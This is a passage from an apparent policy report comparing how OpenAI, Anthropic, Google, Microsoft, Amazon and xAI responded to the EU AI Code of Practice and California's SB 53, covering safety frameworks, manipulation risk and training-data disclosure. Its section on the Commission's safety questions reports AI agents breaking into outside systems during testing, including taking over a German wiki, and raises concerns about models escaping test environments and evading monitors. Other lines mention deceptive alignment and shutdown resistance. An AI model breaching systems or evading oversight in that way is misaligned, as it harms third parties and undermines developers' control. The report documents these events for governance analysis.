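| A decision every six months on whether to update a Model Report | The Code |
| Publication of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | SB 53 |

OpenAI took most of its risk categories from the Code but kept its own measures of dangerous capability. For example, a model reaches Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats if it can give a novice with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat. It reaches Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the same thresholds, named High and Critical. The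 Code requires measurable tiers, and for these risks OpenAI met the requirement largely by renaming thresholds it had set three months before the Code appeared.

The EU's influence is clearer in which models the framework covers. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. OpenAI's framework covers models above either threshold, so the EU rule brings in models that California's law would leave out.

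### The return of manipulation

The return of harmful manipulation to an OpenAI framework is the best evidence that the Code changed the company's policy. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. The April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as rules for how its models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. Three months later, the Code made manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. SB 53 does not list manipulation, so the Code is the most likely reason for its return.

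The public document suggests that the return of manipulation as a risk category has changed little so far. OpenAI sets out three tiers for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, and calls its approach to it "exploratory". The company says it is still in the early stages of developing a way to assess the risk, and that monitoring after release may address it better than testing before release. This is close to what OpenAI was already doing after it dropped persuasion in 2025.

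The Code requires signatories to decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, and monitoring a new model produces evidence only after that decision. It is still reasonable to argue for relying on monitoring, because the harm from an influence operation depends on how many accounts its organisers run and whom they reach, which a test of the model alone may not reveal. The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain tiers that the public summary leaves out, but if it doesn't, OpenAI does not yet meet a commitment it has signed.

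Much of the loss-of-control section is also exploratory. OpenAI says that the section's three tiers may change substantially, except where they concern self-improvement (AI that improves AI). The company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had already set thresholds for self-improvement, biological and chemical threats, and cybersecurity. So OpenAI's new framework is firmer on the risks that the company had already chosen to measure than on those that it covers mainly because of the Code.

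OpenAI writes that the legal document meets "baseline legal requirements", and it uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. "Baseline" implies that the law requires less than OpenAI's own standards. That is plausible for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the legal document goes further on manipulation, a risk that OpenAI had removed from its own policy. Keeping two documents also lets OpenAI revise its voluntary practices without changing what it has promised regulators.

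Some commitments in OpenAI's framework are weaker than the Code's requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares company policies with the Code, which requires signatories to base decisions about "model development, release, and use" on whether the risks are acceptable. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose risks are too high, but makes no equally explicit promise to stop developing it or using it internally. It also says it "may" seek advice from outside experts, whereas the Code normally requires independent evaluators to test a model with systemic risk.

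Other promises apply only in Europe. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", while a US company in the group is responsible for compliance in California. OpenAI promises to update the Model Report if new evidence undermines the case for a model's safety, but only for models subject to the AI Act. It also promises a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code, but makes no equivalent promise for SB 53. A company can easily confine governance and reporting duties like these to one market.

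### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. In the announcement, Anthropic presented it as the framework that SB 53 requires and did not mention the EU. The framework covered cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation.

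Anthropic now lists harmful manipulation among the risks its framework covers, on a page last updated on 23 July 2026. It describes the framework, as it did in December, as serving SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Anthropic does not name the EU there, but the Code is the most likely reason for the addition. The AI Office's enforcement powers were due to begin ten days after that update. The Code doesn't require full publication, so Anthropic may also have given the AI Office a separate framework earlier. The change in the public version doesn't show when Anthropic began to assess the risk.

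The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is still Anthropic's own policy, and version 3.0 (2026) calls it "our voluntary framework". Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research and development, and misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. Like OpenAI, Anthropic left manipulation out of its own thresholds but included it in the document it wrote for regulators.

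In other respects the voluntary policy may go further than the law. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and whether to continue developing and releasing them, and outside reviewers can examine these reports. The Code requires much less publication, so Anthropic could stop publishing them and still comply with the Code if it met the Code's own reporting duties.

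### Copyright and training data

A company can sign all three chapters and still give one of them less attention. Two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, OpenAI described the Code in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) as a framework for "transparency, safety, and security" and did not mention copyright. Its help page, *EU AI Act*, does link to a form for complaints under the Copyright chapter. The page doesn't include a summary of OpenAI's copyright policy, which the Code encourages signatories to publish but doesn't require. Anthropic explains its rules on a page about its web crawlers.

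For their newest models, both companies now publish the training summary that the AI Act requires, using a template from the AI Office. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists similar amounts of text and images but no audio or video. Anthropic also used printed texts it had acquired.

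The summaries do little to help a writer or photographer who wants to know whether a company used their work. OpenAI names only one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. Under the template, companies should list the most relevant domain names that their crawlers visited, but OpenAI and Anthropic instead describe types of website, such as technical documentation or government resources.

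The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries by a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. OpenAI's summary of an earlier model received the same grades as Astra's. According to the lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), that summary lost points mainly for general statements where the template encourages detail. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the lab objects that Anthropic lists neither the services from which it collected user data nor the models that generated its synthetic data. These grades are researchers' judgements, not a regulator's, and the lab also deducted points for minor faults such as the format of a date.

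Late publication is a more serious failing than vague wording, because a provider that publishes nothing has plainly missed a legal duty. OpenAI released GPT-5 without an adequate summary of its training content in August 2025, five days after the duty began, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. It put GPT-5.5 on the EU market on 23 April 2026, but the version of the summary that the AI Accountability Lab first assessed was dated 26 June, and the current version, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), is dated 29 July. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office could start imposing fines. GPT-6 Astra came out after enforcement began, and OpenAI had its summary ready one day before the EU release.

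Anthropic dated its Claude Opus 5 summary 23 July 2026, the day it released the model in the EU. But the AI Accountability Lab could not find summaries for six earlier Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6, or for several OpenAI models, including Sora 2 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The lab calls this list preliminary, and some models may share a summary with a related one. Even so, the dates suggest that approaching enforcement did more than signing the code to make the companies publish.

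Both companies say that their crawlers respect robots.txt, but Anthropic adds "where appropriate", which the Code's commitment doesn't include. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also differs from the Code on piracy. The Code's commitment covers websites that European authorities have identified, whereas OpenAI says it uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets "as a signal" when filtering its data. OpenAI may check European lists too, but it doesn't mention any. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 doesn't describe using any list of piracy sites.

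Opt-outs are also limited because they mostly affect future collection. OpenAI gives the crawling period for GPT-6 Astra as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in 2015, so the older pages probably came from someone else's archive. Website owners could not have blocked OpenAI's crawler by name in those years because it did not exist yet.

The best sign of a worldwide copyright practice comes from Anthropic. On 30 October 2026, it began to recognise a new machine-readable signal that websites can use to refuse AI training in general. The signal follows a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. If a website's robots.txt file also has a rule that names Anthropic's training crawler, that rule takes priority. Anthropic says it is introducing the change globally, as non-divisibility predicts for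 training data. It does not attribute the change to the Code, but the Code requires signatories to follow widely recognised signals of this kind.

The summaries also have a possible cause outside the EU, a separate California law that requires developers to describe their training data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's early disclosures under that law were also general. Both companies would therefore publish something about their data even without the EU's rules, though not in the form the AI Office requires.

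### The Commission's questions about safety

Under the Code's objectives, which Zacherl reproduces on a website, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The most prominent test of this principle came in summer 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during testing.

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked both companies for information about the incidents. Uuk describes follow-up questions in November, including one about whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. That question is directly relevant to OpenAI's own framework, under which a model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control partly by showing that it can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its written reasoning. If new models are harder to monitor, OpenAI may have to decide whether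 they have reached that tier, even though it still calls the tier exploratory.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to investigate both companies and could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

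The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether this exemption covers models that escape from a test environment. The duties for models with systemic risk apply once a provider places a model on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for one of the breaches was an internal research model it had never released. But Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter argue the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

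OpenAI's framework may reach further than the Act here. OpenAI applies it "in some cases" to models that it uses only internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An agent that breaks out of a test environment seems to fit that description. The clause closely resembles one in SB 53, so if it covers such an agent, California's law has probably contributed more to this commitment than the EU's.

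OpenAI has also used the EU's reporting system. According to The Next Web, it filed an incident report after its agents took over a German wiki, although nobody had shown measurable harm. Filing the report shows some cooperation, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards met the Code's standard.

### Access to new models in Europe

Neither company has withdrawn its main models from the EU. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 there on the same day as elsewhere, according to dates from Anthropic and the AI Accountability Lab. OpenAI has delayed some products. It launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not release it in the EU until about two months later. In July 2025, days after announcing that it would sign the Code, it launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, but did not make it available in the European Economic Area. Both launches came before the Act's duties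 for general-purpose models began, so they are weak evidence about the effect of those duties.

Anthropic's most notable restriction applied worldwide. In April 2026 it gave only a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* The group included launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* reported on 28 May 2026 that Commission officials were travelling to San Francisco to ask for access.

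OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure over Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic's signature had evidently not been enough to get the Commission access to Mythos. Anthropic had also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would make sure it received access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

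Anthropic later released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version for general use with more safeguards. The Norwegian research centre Simula described both as "currently closed down" in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic has since published EU training summaries for the models' successors, so it continued to release such models in Europe after the closure.

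### The four tests applied

Both companies have stayed in the EU market, where they act as providers through Irish subsidiaries and continue to release leading models. OpenAI's product delays were temporary, partial exits. The restrictions on Mythos were not an exit from Europe, because most customers elsewhere could not use the model either.

Judging by the public evidence, neither company fully meets the EU rules. Both have a safety framework and publish training summaries, but some summaries came late or are missing, and the existing ones lack information called for in the template. OpenAI also has no public tier for manipulation, which is a gap unless its full framework includes one. It is too early to count the safety incidents as breaches of the Act, because the Commission has not opened a formal case and the law's reach is disputed. Anthropic does slightly better on the timing of its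 newest summaries, and OpenAI on giving the Commission early access to a model.

Whether the companies follow the same practices outside Europe depends on the practice. OpenAI limits some reporting duties and oversight by its Irish company's board to Europe. Both companies describe their tests and crawler rules without regional limits, and Anthropic has promised to apply its new opt-out signal globally. OpenAI also uses one framework for both EU law and California's SB 53. SB 53 requires developers to comply with the framework they publish, so California may be able to enforce some of what OpenAI wrote for the EU. But OpenAI's promises on manipulation so far include very little that anyone could enforce.

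Most of the safety work would probably have happened without the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing safety policies in 2023, and OpenAI set its main capability thresholds before the Code was final. SB 53 gave both companies a separate reason to publish frameworks. A law that requires what a company already does can still matter, because it makes the practice harder to drop later. Anthropic made this argument in favour of SB 53. For example, OpenAI dropped persuasion risk from its voluntary policy in 2025, but it cannot formally do the same under the Code while it remains a signatory to the safety chapter.

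The addition of manipulation is therefore the closest either company comes to a de facto Brussels effect in safety policy. Both now list it as a risk of models they sell worldwide, and neither company's policy included it when the Code appeared. At OpenAI, the addition has so far mostly changed the written policy rather than what the company does. Anthropic's framework has a tiered system for assessing the risks it covers, but the company's short public description does not show whether adding manipulation has changed how it tests or releases a model.

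## Google, Microsoft and Amazon: large platform companies that signed

Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all three chapters of the Code in the summer of 2025. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, they earn most of their money from products other than AI models, such as advertising, software, online retail and cloud computing. Leaving Europe would have cost them far more than their AI model sales there, so they were never likely to do it. It is less clear whether the Code changed how they test and release their models, especially at Google, which criticised the Code in the statement announcing that it would sign.

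### Signing with objections

On 30 July 2025, three days before the duties for providers began, Google announced that it would sign the Code. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to the European economy by 2034. It considered the final Code better than the first drafts, but worried that the Code and the AI Act would slow the development and release of AI in Europe. Its specific concerns were departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

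The worry about trade secrets probably concerns the documentation form and the reports that signatories send to the AI Office. The Act requires the AI Office to keep this information confidential, so the main danger is a leak. It's less clear what the complaint about approvals refers to, because signatories don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

Google signed the code in full and opted out of no measures, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). It could have left out the Copyright chapter, as xAI did. This is some evidence against selective compliance, since Google accepted a chapter it had criticised. However, the chapter may have required little change from Google. Since September 2023, websites anywhere in the world have been able to use a robots.txt rule called Google-Extended to opt out of having their pages used to train Google's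 Gemini models. The rule doesn't keep pages out of the AI answers in Google Search, and in December 2025 the Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI.

Microsoft was more welcoming. Its president, Brad Smith, said on 18 July that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents, according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). Smith also welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with the industry. Microsoft had signed by 31 July, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Its head of European government affairs, Nanna-Louise Linde, called for simplification in a LinkedIn post quoted by CIO Dive, a milder complaint than Google's. Amazon was on the Commission's first list of signatories on 1 August.

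### Business customers and experience with regulators

All three companies run large cloud businesses, and many of their European customers build products on AI models rented from them. The promise to inform companies that build on a model, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, matters most to these customers. For example, a firm that uses Gemini in software for screening job applicants has its own duties under the AI Act. If Google tells it nothing about the model, the firm can't easily meet those duties and could buy from a competitor instead. Cloud companies therefore have a commercial reason to provide documentation, which may also apply to customers outside Europe.

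Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models to its cloud customers and uses them in Copilot, its AI assistant, while Amazon offers Anthropic's models. Under the Act, a model's developer is normally its provider, so Microsoft and Amazon are mainly responsible for the models they develop themselves, such as Microsoft's MAI and Amazon's Nova. Signing the safety chapter probably commits them to less work than it does Google, whose main AI products run on its own models.

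The three also know EU regulators well. The Commission fined Google more than €8 billion in three competition cases between 2017 and 2019, and its disputes with Microsoft go back further. All three are designated gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. They employ many people to deal with EU rules, and they have reason to stay on reasonable terms with the Commission because it also decides their competition cases. But Meta has just as much experience with EU regulators and refused to sign, so experience alone doesn't explain their decision. Meta has no comparable cloud business, which suggests that business customers were probably the more important factor, although one comparison isn't enough to be sure.

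### Google's framework before and after the Code

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, more than a year before the Code. It is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. The second version appeared in February 2025. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) summarises it as covering misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers did not intend.

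Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September, ten weeks after the Code. This version added a level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as a likely result.

Google and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) both call this risk "harmful manipulation", and both definitions refer to beliefs and behaviour. The Code gives particular weight to influence over several exchanges with a model. Google's definition is narrower in one respect, because it requires harm "at severe scale".

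In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) attributed the new version to work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice. The framework never mentions the EU, but its wording suggests the Code was one of its sources. Google promises to update the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has "materially undermined" the framework's adequacy or Google's adherence to it. The Code has almost the same sentence. Google also uses terms such as "post-market monitoring" and "model independent information", which the Code defines in its glossary.

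Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out on 17 April 2026. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that it is the only update Google released without a press release. By then SB 53 was in force in California, and several of the changes fit both laws:

| Change in Google's framework | Version | In the Code | In SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
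| Harmful manipulation as a risk | 3.0 | Compulsory | Not listed |
| A yearly review, or an earlier one if needed | 3.0 | Almost the same wording | Yearly review |
| Stronger protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups | 3.1 | Defines both threats | Protection against internal and external parties |
| A section on internal governance | 3.1 | Description of who is responsible for what | Governance practices |
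| A list of changes | 3.1 | Changes, reasons, date and version number | Material changes, with reasons |

The Code is more likely than California's SB 53 to have caused the changes in version 3.0. The governor signed SB 53 a week after Google published that version, and the law doesn't cover manipulation. The changes in version 3.1 could have come from the Code, SB 53, or both.

Some of these changes are small. The governance section is a single paragraph that names no committee or officer. Google's list of changes mostly omits the reasons for them, though the AI Office may have received a fuller list.

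The security change is more substantial. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google raised its recommended protection from level 2 to "2+" on a scale based on work by the research organisation RAND. The higher level can include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. The Code calls for companies to consider similar attackers, and describes a non-state threat as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. But Google had already written in version 3.0 that its actual security might commonly exceed its recommendations, so the new level may partly describe existing practice.

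### Tests of manipulation

Google has gone further than OpenAI in addressing manipulation, which has no tiers in OpenAI's public framework. A Google DeepMind representative described new tests, including studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

In March, Google DeepMind (2026) explained its method for testing how well AI manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily a model attempts it (propensity). Researchers measure what participants think about a subject, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups in which an AI model steers them, explicitly in one and not explicitly in the other. Afterwards, they measure participants' attitudes again and look for changes in behaviour.

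These tests are the best evidence that any of the three companies changed its conduct. The Code is unlikely to be the only cause, because Google researchers had already published tests of persuasion and deception in Gemini models in March 2024. The Code may have turned this research into a regular part of deciding whether a model is safe to release. Google still calls the manipulation level "exploratory" in version 3.1 and warns that it may change substantially.

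### One text for the world, with reports for Brussels

Google's public framework has no separate European version. Its safeguards depend on what a model can do rather than where the customer lives, so a change made because of the Code also applies to models sold in the United States or India.

Google's framework provides for much less reporting than the Code does. In it, Google says it aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The Code requires signatories to submit Model Reports for models with systemic risk even when they consider those models safe, and Google doesn't offer other governments anything similar in the framework. Reporting is easy to confine to Europe and has not visibly spread, as non-divisibility predicts.

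Google's framework also seems less strict than the Code about comparisons with other models. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may take into account that other companies' models are just as capable and have few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. The Code allows such comparisons only if the company knows enough about how the other model works, and that model either was on the market before the Code or has passed a full risk assessment. Google's framework contains no such conditions. If Google used this weaker standard in Europe, it could fail to meet its commitments under the Code.

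Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, five months before the Code. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework covered the first two and the automation of AI research. Neither company wrote a separate version for Europe, and neither framework covered manipulation. The Code requires signatories to cover manipulation, so the documents the two companies give the AI Office about any of their own models with systemic risk should go beyond those first frameworks. But the public may never see those documents, so it might not know if the companies' testing changed.

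### Products that reached Europe late

European users have often waited longer for these companies' AI products, but the best-known delays have causes other than the Code. Google launched Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, in the United States in May 2024 and in the first EU countries in March 2025. Competition law is a likelier reason for this delay than the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act restricts how Google can favour its own services in search, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun.

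Microsoft left the European Economic Area out of the first release of Copilot in Windows in September 2023, while it was preparing for the Digital Markets Act. Amazon began offering Alexa+, the generative version of its voice assistant, in the United States in early 2025. Customers in many other countries, including Canada, also had to wait, so the delay of Alexa+ in Europe is weak evidence that EU law held it back.

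These cases show that the three companies can treat Europe separately when they want to. Microsoft, for example, lets Windows users in the European Economic Area remove its Edge browser because of the Digital Markets Act. Windows has more than a billion users, which suggests that separate versions need not be very expensive when they differ in settings or features. The companies therefore probably have another reason for not having separate safety frameworks. Either they find it hard to divide the testing of a single model by region, or the Code requires so little extra that they have no reason to try.

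### The labelling code

In July 2026 Google signed a second voluntary code, again with objections. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is separate from the Code for general-purpose models and helps companies comply with Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires them to mark and label AI-generated content. Google announced its signature on 24 July, three days before the European Commission's deadline for the first list of signatories.

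In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026), who heads Google's relations with the EU institutions, supported transparency but warned that more rules could conflict with Europe's own goals of competitiveness and simplification while the technology was still developing. Massin also argued that too many overlapping labels would confuse people.

According to PPC Land (2026), the code requires companies to mark images, audio and video in at least two ways: with signed metadata that records where a file came from, and with a watermark that people can't perceive. Companies must also watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and offer a free tool for checking whether their systems produced a piece of content. By 2 February 2027, their detection tools must work with those of other companies.

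Google already had much of this. It launched its watermarking system, SynthID, in 2023, and since December 2025 Gemini app users have been able to check whether a video came from Google's AI. YouTube, which Google owns, uses both watermarks and metadata to label AI content automatically. Google may still need to do new work to provide the free detection tool and meet the 2027 deadline. But a rule that makes competitors adopt watermarking could also help Google by making SynthID a common standard. One way to meet the deadline is to share a detection system, and Google is already promoting SynthID to other companies, including OpenAI, Apple and Nvidia.

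The European Commission (2026) lists Google as a signatory of Section 1, which covers the companies that provide AI systems. It lists none of the three companies under Section 2, which covers the visible labels that users of these systems must put on deepfakes and some published text. Google may have labelling duties too, because it runs platforms and advertising services as well as AI models. PPC Land reports that Google has made advertisers responsible for disclosing AI content in its advertising products. This looks like selective compliance, although the Commission invited companies to sign only the sections that applied to them, and OpenAI and Anthropic are also missing from Section 2.

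Microsoft also signed Section 1, while Amazon was on neither list in November 2026. Meta, which had rejected the Code for general-purpose models, signed Section 1 with objections much like Google's (PPC Land, 2026). Signing with objections lets a company gain the legal advantages of signing while it continues to argue for lighter rules.

### Cheap signatures or changed conduct

There is good evidence that signing required little change from these companies. All three had published safety frameworks before the Code. This was not unusual, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies. Google also had a training opt-out before the Code and a watermarking system before the labelling code. It had commented on drafts of the Code and thought the final version had improved. The Code may therefore resemble Google's framework partly because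 the drafters learned from the companies.

The view that signing required little change doesn't explain version 3.0 of Google's framework very well. The first two versions had no level for manipulation. Google added one ten weeks after the Code made covering that risk compulsory, along with a review clause in nearly the Code's words. OpenAI and Anthropic later added manipulation to their regulatory frameworks as well. Google may have been planning the change anyway, as its earlier research suggests, but the Code probably affected the timing and how Google described the risk. For Microsoft and Amazon, the public evidence better fits the view that signing required little change, mostly because so little of what they do under the Code is public.

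### Results on the four tests

All three companies pass the first test because they have stayed in the EU market and their best-known product delays came from other laws or from gradual launches.

It is harder to say whether they meet the EU rules there. Google's public framework covers the four compulsory risks, but its treatment of competitors' models and its exploratory levels leave gaps. Only the AI Office can check these against the full documents. The Commission has not publicly accused any of the three of breaching the rules for general-purpose models, but enforcement is still new.

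Google comes closest to passing the third test. It applies one framework and one opt-out rule worldwide, and the models it tests are sold everywhere. Its reports to the AI Office appear to have no equivalent outside the EU. Microsoft and Amazon also began with single worldwide frameworks, but it is unclear whether they have applied anything they added for the Code beyond the EU.

On the fourth test, most of what the three companies do began before the Code or has another plausible cause, such as business customers or SB 53. The main exception is Google's work on manipulation, which is a stronger case of a de facto Brussels effect than OpenAI's because Google has defined a threshold and run experiments with people. But Google has not publicly committed to a fixed standard for manipulation, so it could later weaken the threshold without breaking a promise to anyone outside the EU.

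## xAI: signing one chapter of three

On 31 July 2025, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, announced that it would sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It did not sign the other two, objecting to the Code's treatment of copyright. Google had made a similar complaint a day earlier but still signed all three chapters.

xAI announced its decision in a short post on X, which Shah quotes in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The company wrote that it supports AI safety, but that other parts of the AI Act and the Code contain requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an "over-reach". It didn't list the requirements it considered harmful or mention the Transparency chapter by name.

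The European Commission replied, in one sentence below its list of signatories, that xAI would have to show by alternative adequate means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The same requirement applies to any provider that has not signed.

### What xAI has disclosed in Europe

xAI still had to describe its training data in public, because that duty comes from the Act. The Commission approved the form for doing so, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a week before xAI's announcement.

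xAI published its first summary almost a year later, according to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) bears the date 8 July and gives 14 July as the day the model reached the EU market. The long gap isn't necessarily a breach. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, just before the duty began, and could argue that the versions in between were updates of that model, for which the deadline is August 2027.

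The summary puts Grok 4.5 in the template's highest size bands: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI describes types of website where the template asks for domain names. xAI says it has not signed the Code's commitments on opt-outs. It adds that it "respects opt-out signals", but its only example is X users who have opted out of training, so a newspaper or photographer can't tell whether xAI respects opt-outs on their own websites.

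SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a second version issued under the company's new name, filled part of this gap on 12 August, ten days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The company says it follows instructions not to use crawled web content to train its generative models. Like OpenAI, it also uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets "as a signal" when deciding which websites to exclude. These stated practices come close to two of the main commitments in the Copyright chapter, which the company has not signed. The summary does not mention robots.txt, paywalls, European lists of piracy sites or a contact point for complaints.

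The AI Accountability Lab gives the Grok 4.5 summary a C for both transparency and usefulness. Its usefulness grade is slightly better than those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so by this measure OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the Copyright chapter, tell rights holders less than xAI, which refused to sign it. The lab's preliminary list of missing summaries includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but none from xAI.

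Outsiders cannot see most of the other evidence xAI would use to show compliance, and the Commission has not said publicly whether it considers xAI's measures adequate.

### One company, one market, two answers

xAI is the most informative of the seven companies because it gave different answers to the same regulator on the same day. The size of the European market was the same for all three chapters, so it cannot explain why xAI accepted one and refused two. A comparison between Google and Meta is harder to interpret, since the two companies differ in their products, their customers and their history with the Commission. With xAI, those differences drop out, and the reason must lie in the chapters or in what they would have meant for the company.

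A wish to avoid work doesn't explain the choice either, because the safety chapter is by far the most demanding of the three. A company with that aim would probably have signed the transparency chapter and refused the safety chapter.

xAI's decision to sign only one chapter is consistent with the theory of trading up. Bradford's conditions explain why a company obeys EU law, and xAI could do that without signing any of the code. The European market may well be the reason xAI published a training summary at all. But the decision does count against a looser version of the theory, in which a large market also leads companies to accept a regulator's voluntary commitments.

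### Why xAI might have split its signature

xAI had already promised some of what the safety chapter requires. It published a draft risk management framework in February 2025, and Elon Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years. In 2024 Musk even supported SB 1047, a California safety bill stricter than SB 53, which the governor vetoed. But xAI's practice lagged behind its promises. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and published one only on 20 August. The overlap helps explain why xAI accepted the safety chapter, but not why it refused the other two.

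Signing may also have been more useful for safety than for the other subjects. Article 55 requires providers in general terms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the safety chapter describes how they can do this in a way the AI Office will accept. The duties in Article 53 are easier to meet without the Code because they are more concrete. The Act lists what the technical documentation must contain, and the Commission supplies a template for the training summary. However, xAI has not given this reason, and the other signatories signed all three chapters even though they faced the same situation.

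Copyright was a legal risk for xAI. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have sued the companies behind Grok, alleging that they trained it on pirated books. If xAI had signed the Copyright chapter, rights holders could have compared its promises about paywalls and piracy sites with the evidence from such cases. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already defending copyright suits when they signed, so legal risk alone doesn't explain why xAI didn't.

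xAI does have one source of data that those two lack, the posts on X. European regulators had challenged its use before the Code existed. PhoneArena's *Europe cracks down on X's data practices for AI training* describes how Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X's Irish company to court in 2024 over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. X settled the case by agreeing not to train on the posts it had collected from them between May and August of that year. The dispute was about privacy, not copyright, but it gave xAI a reason to be wary of further promises about its data.

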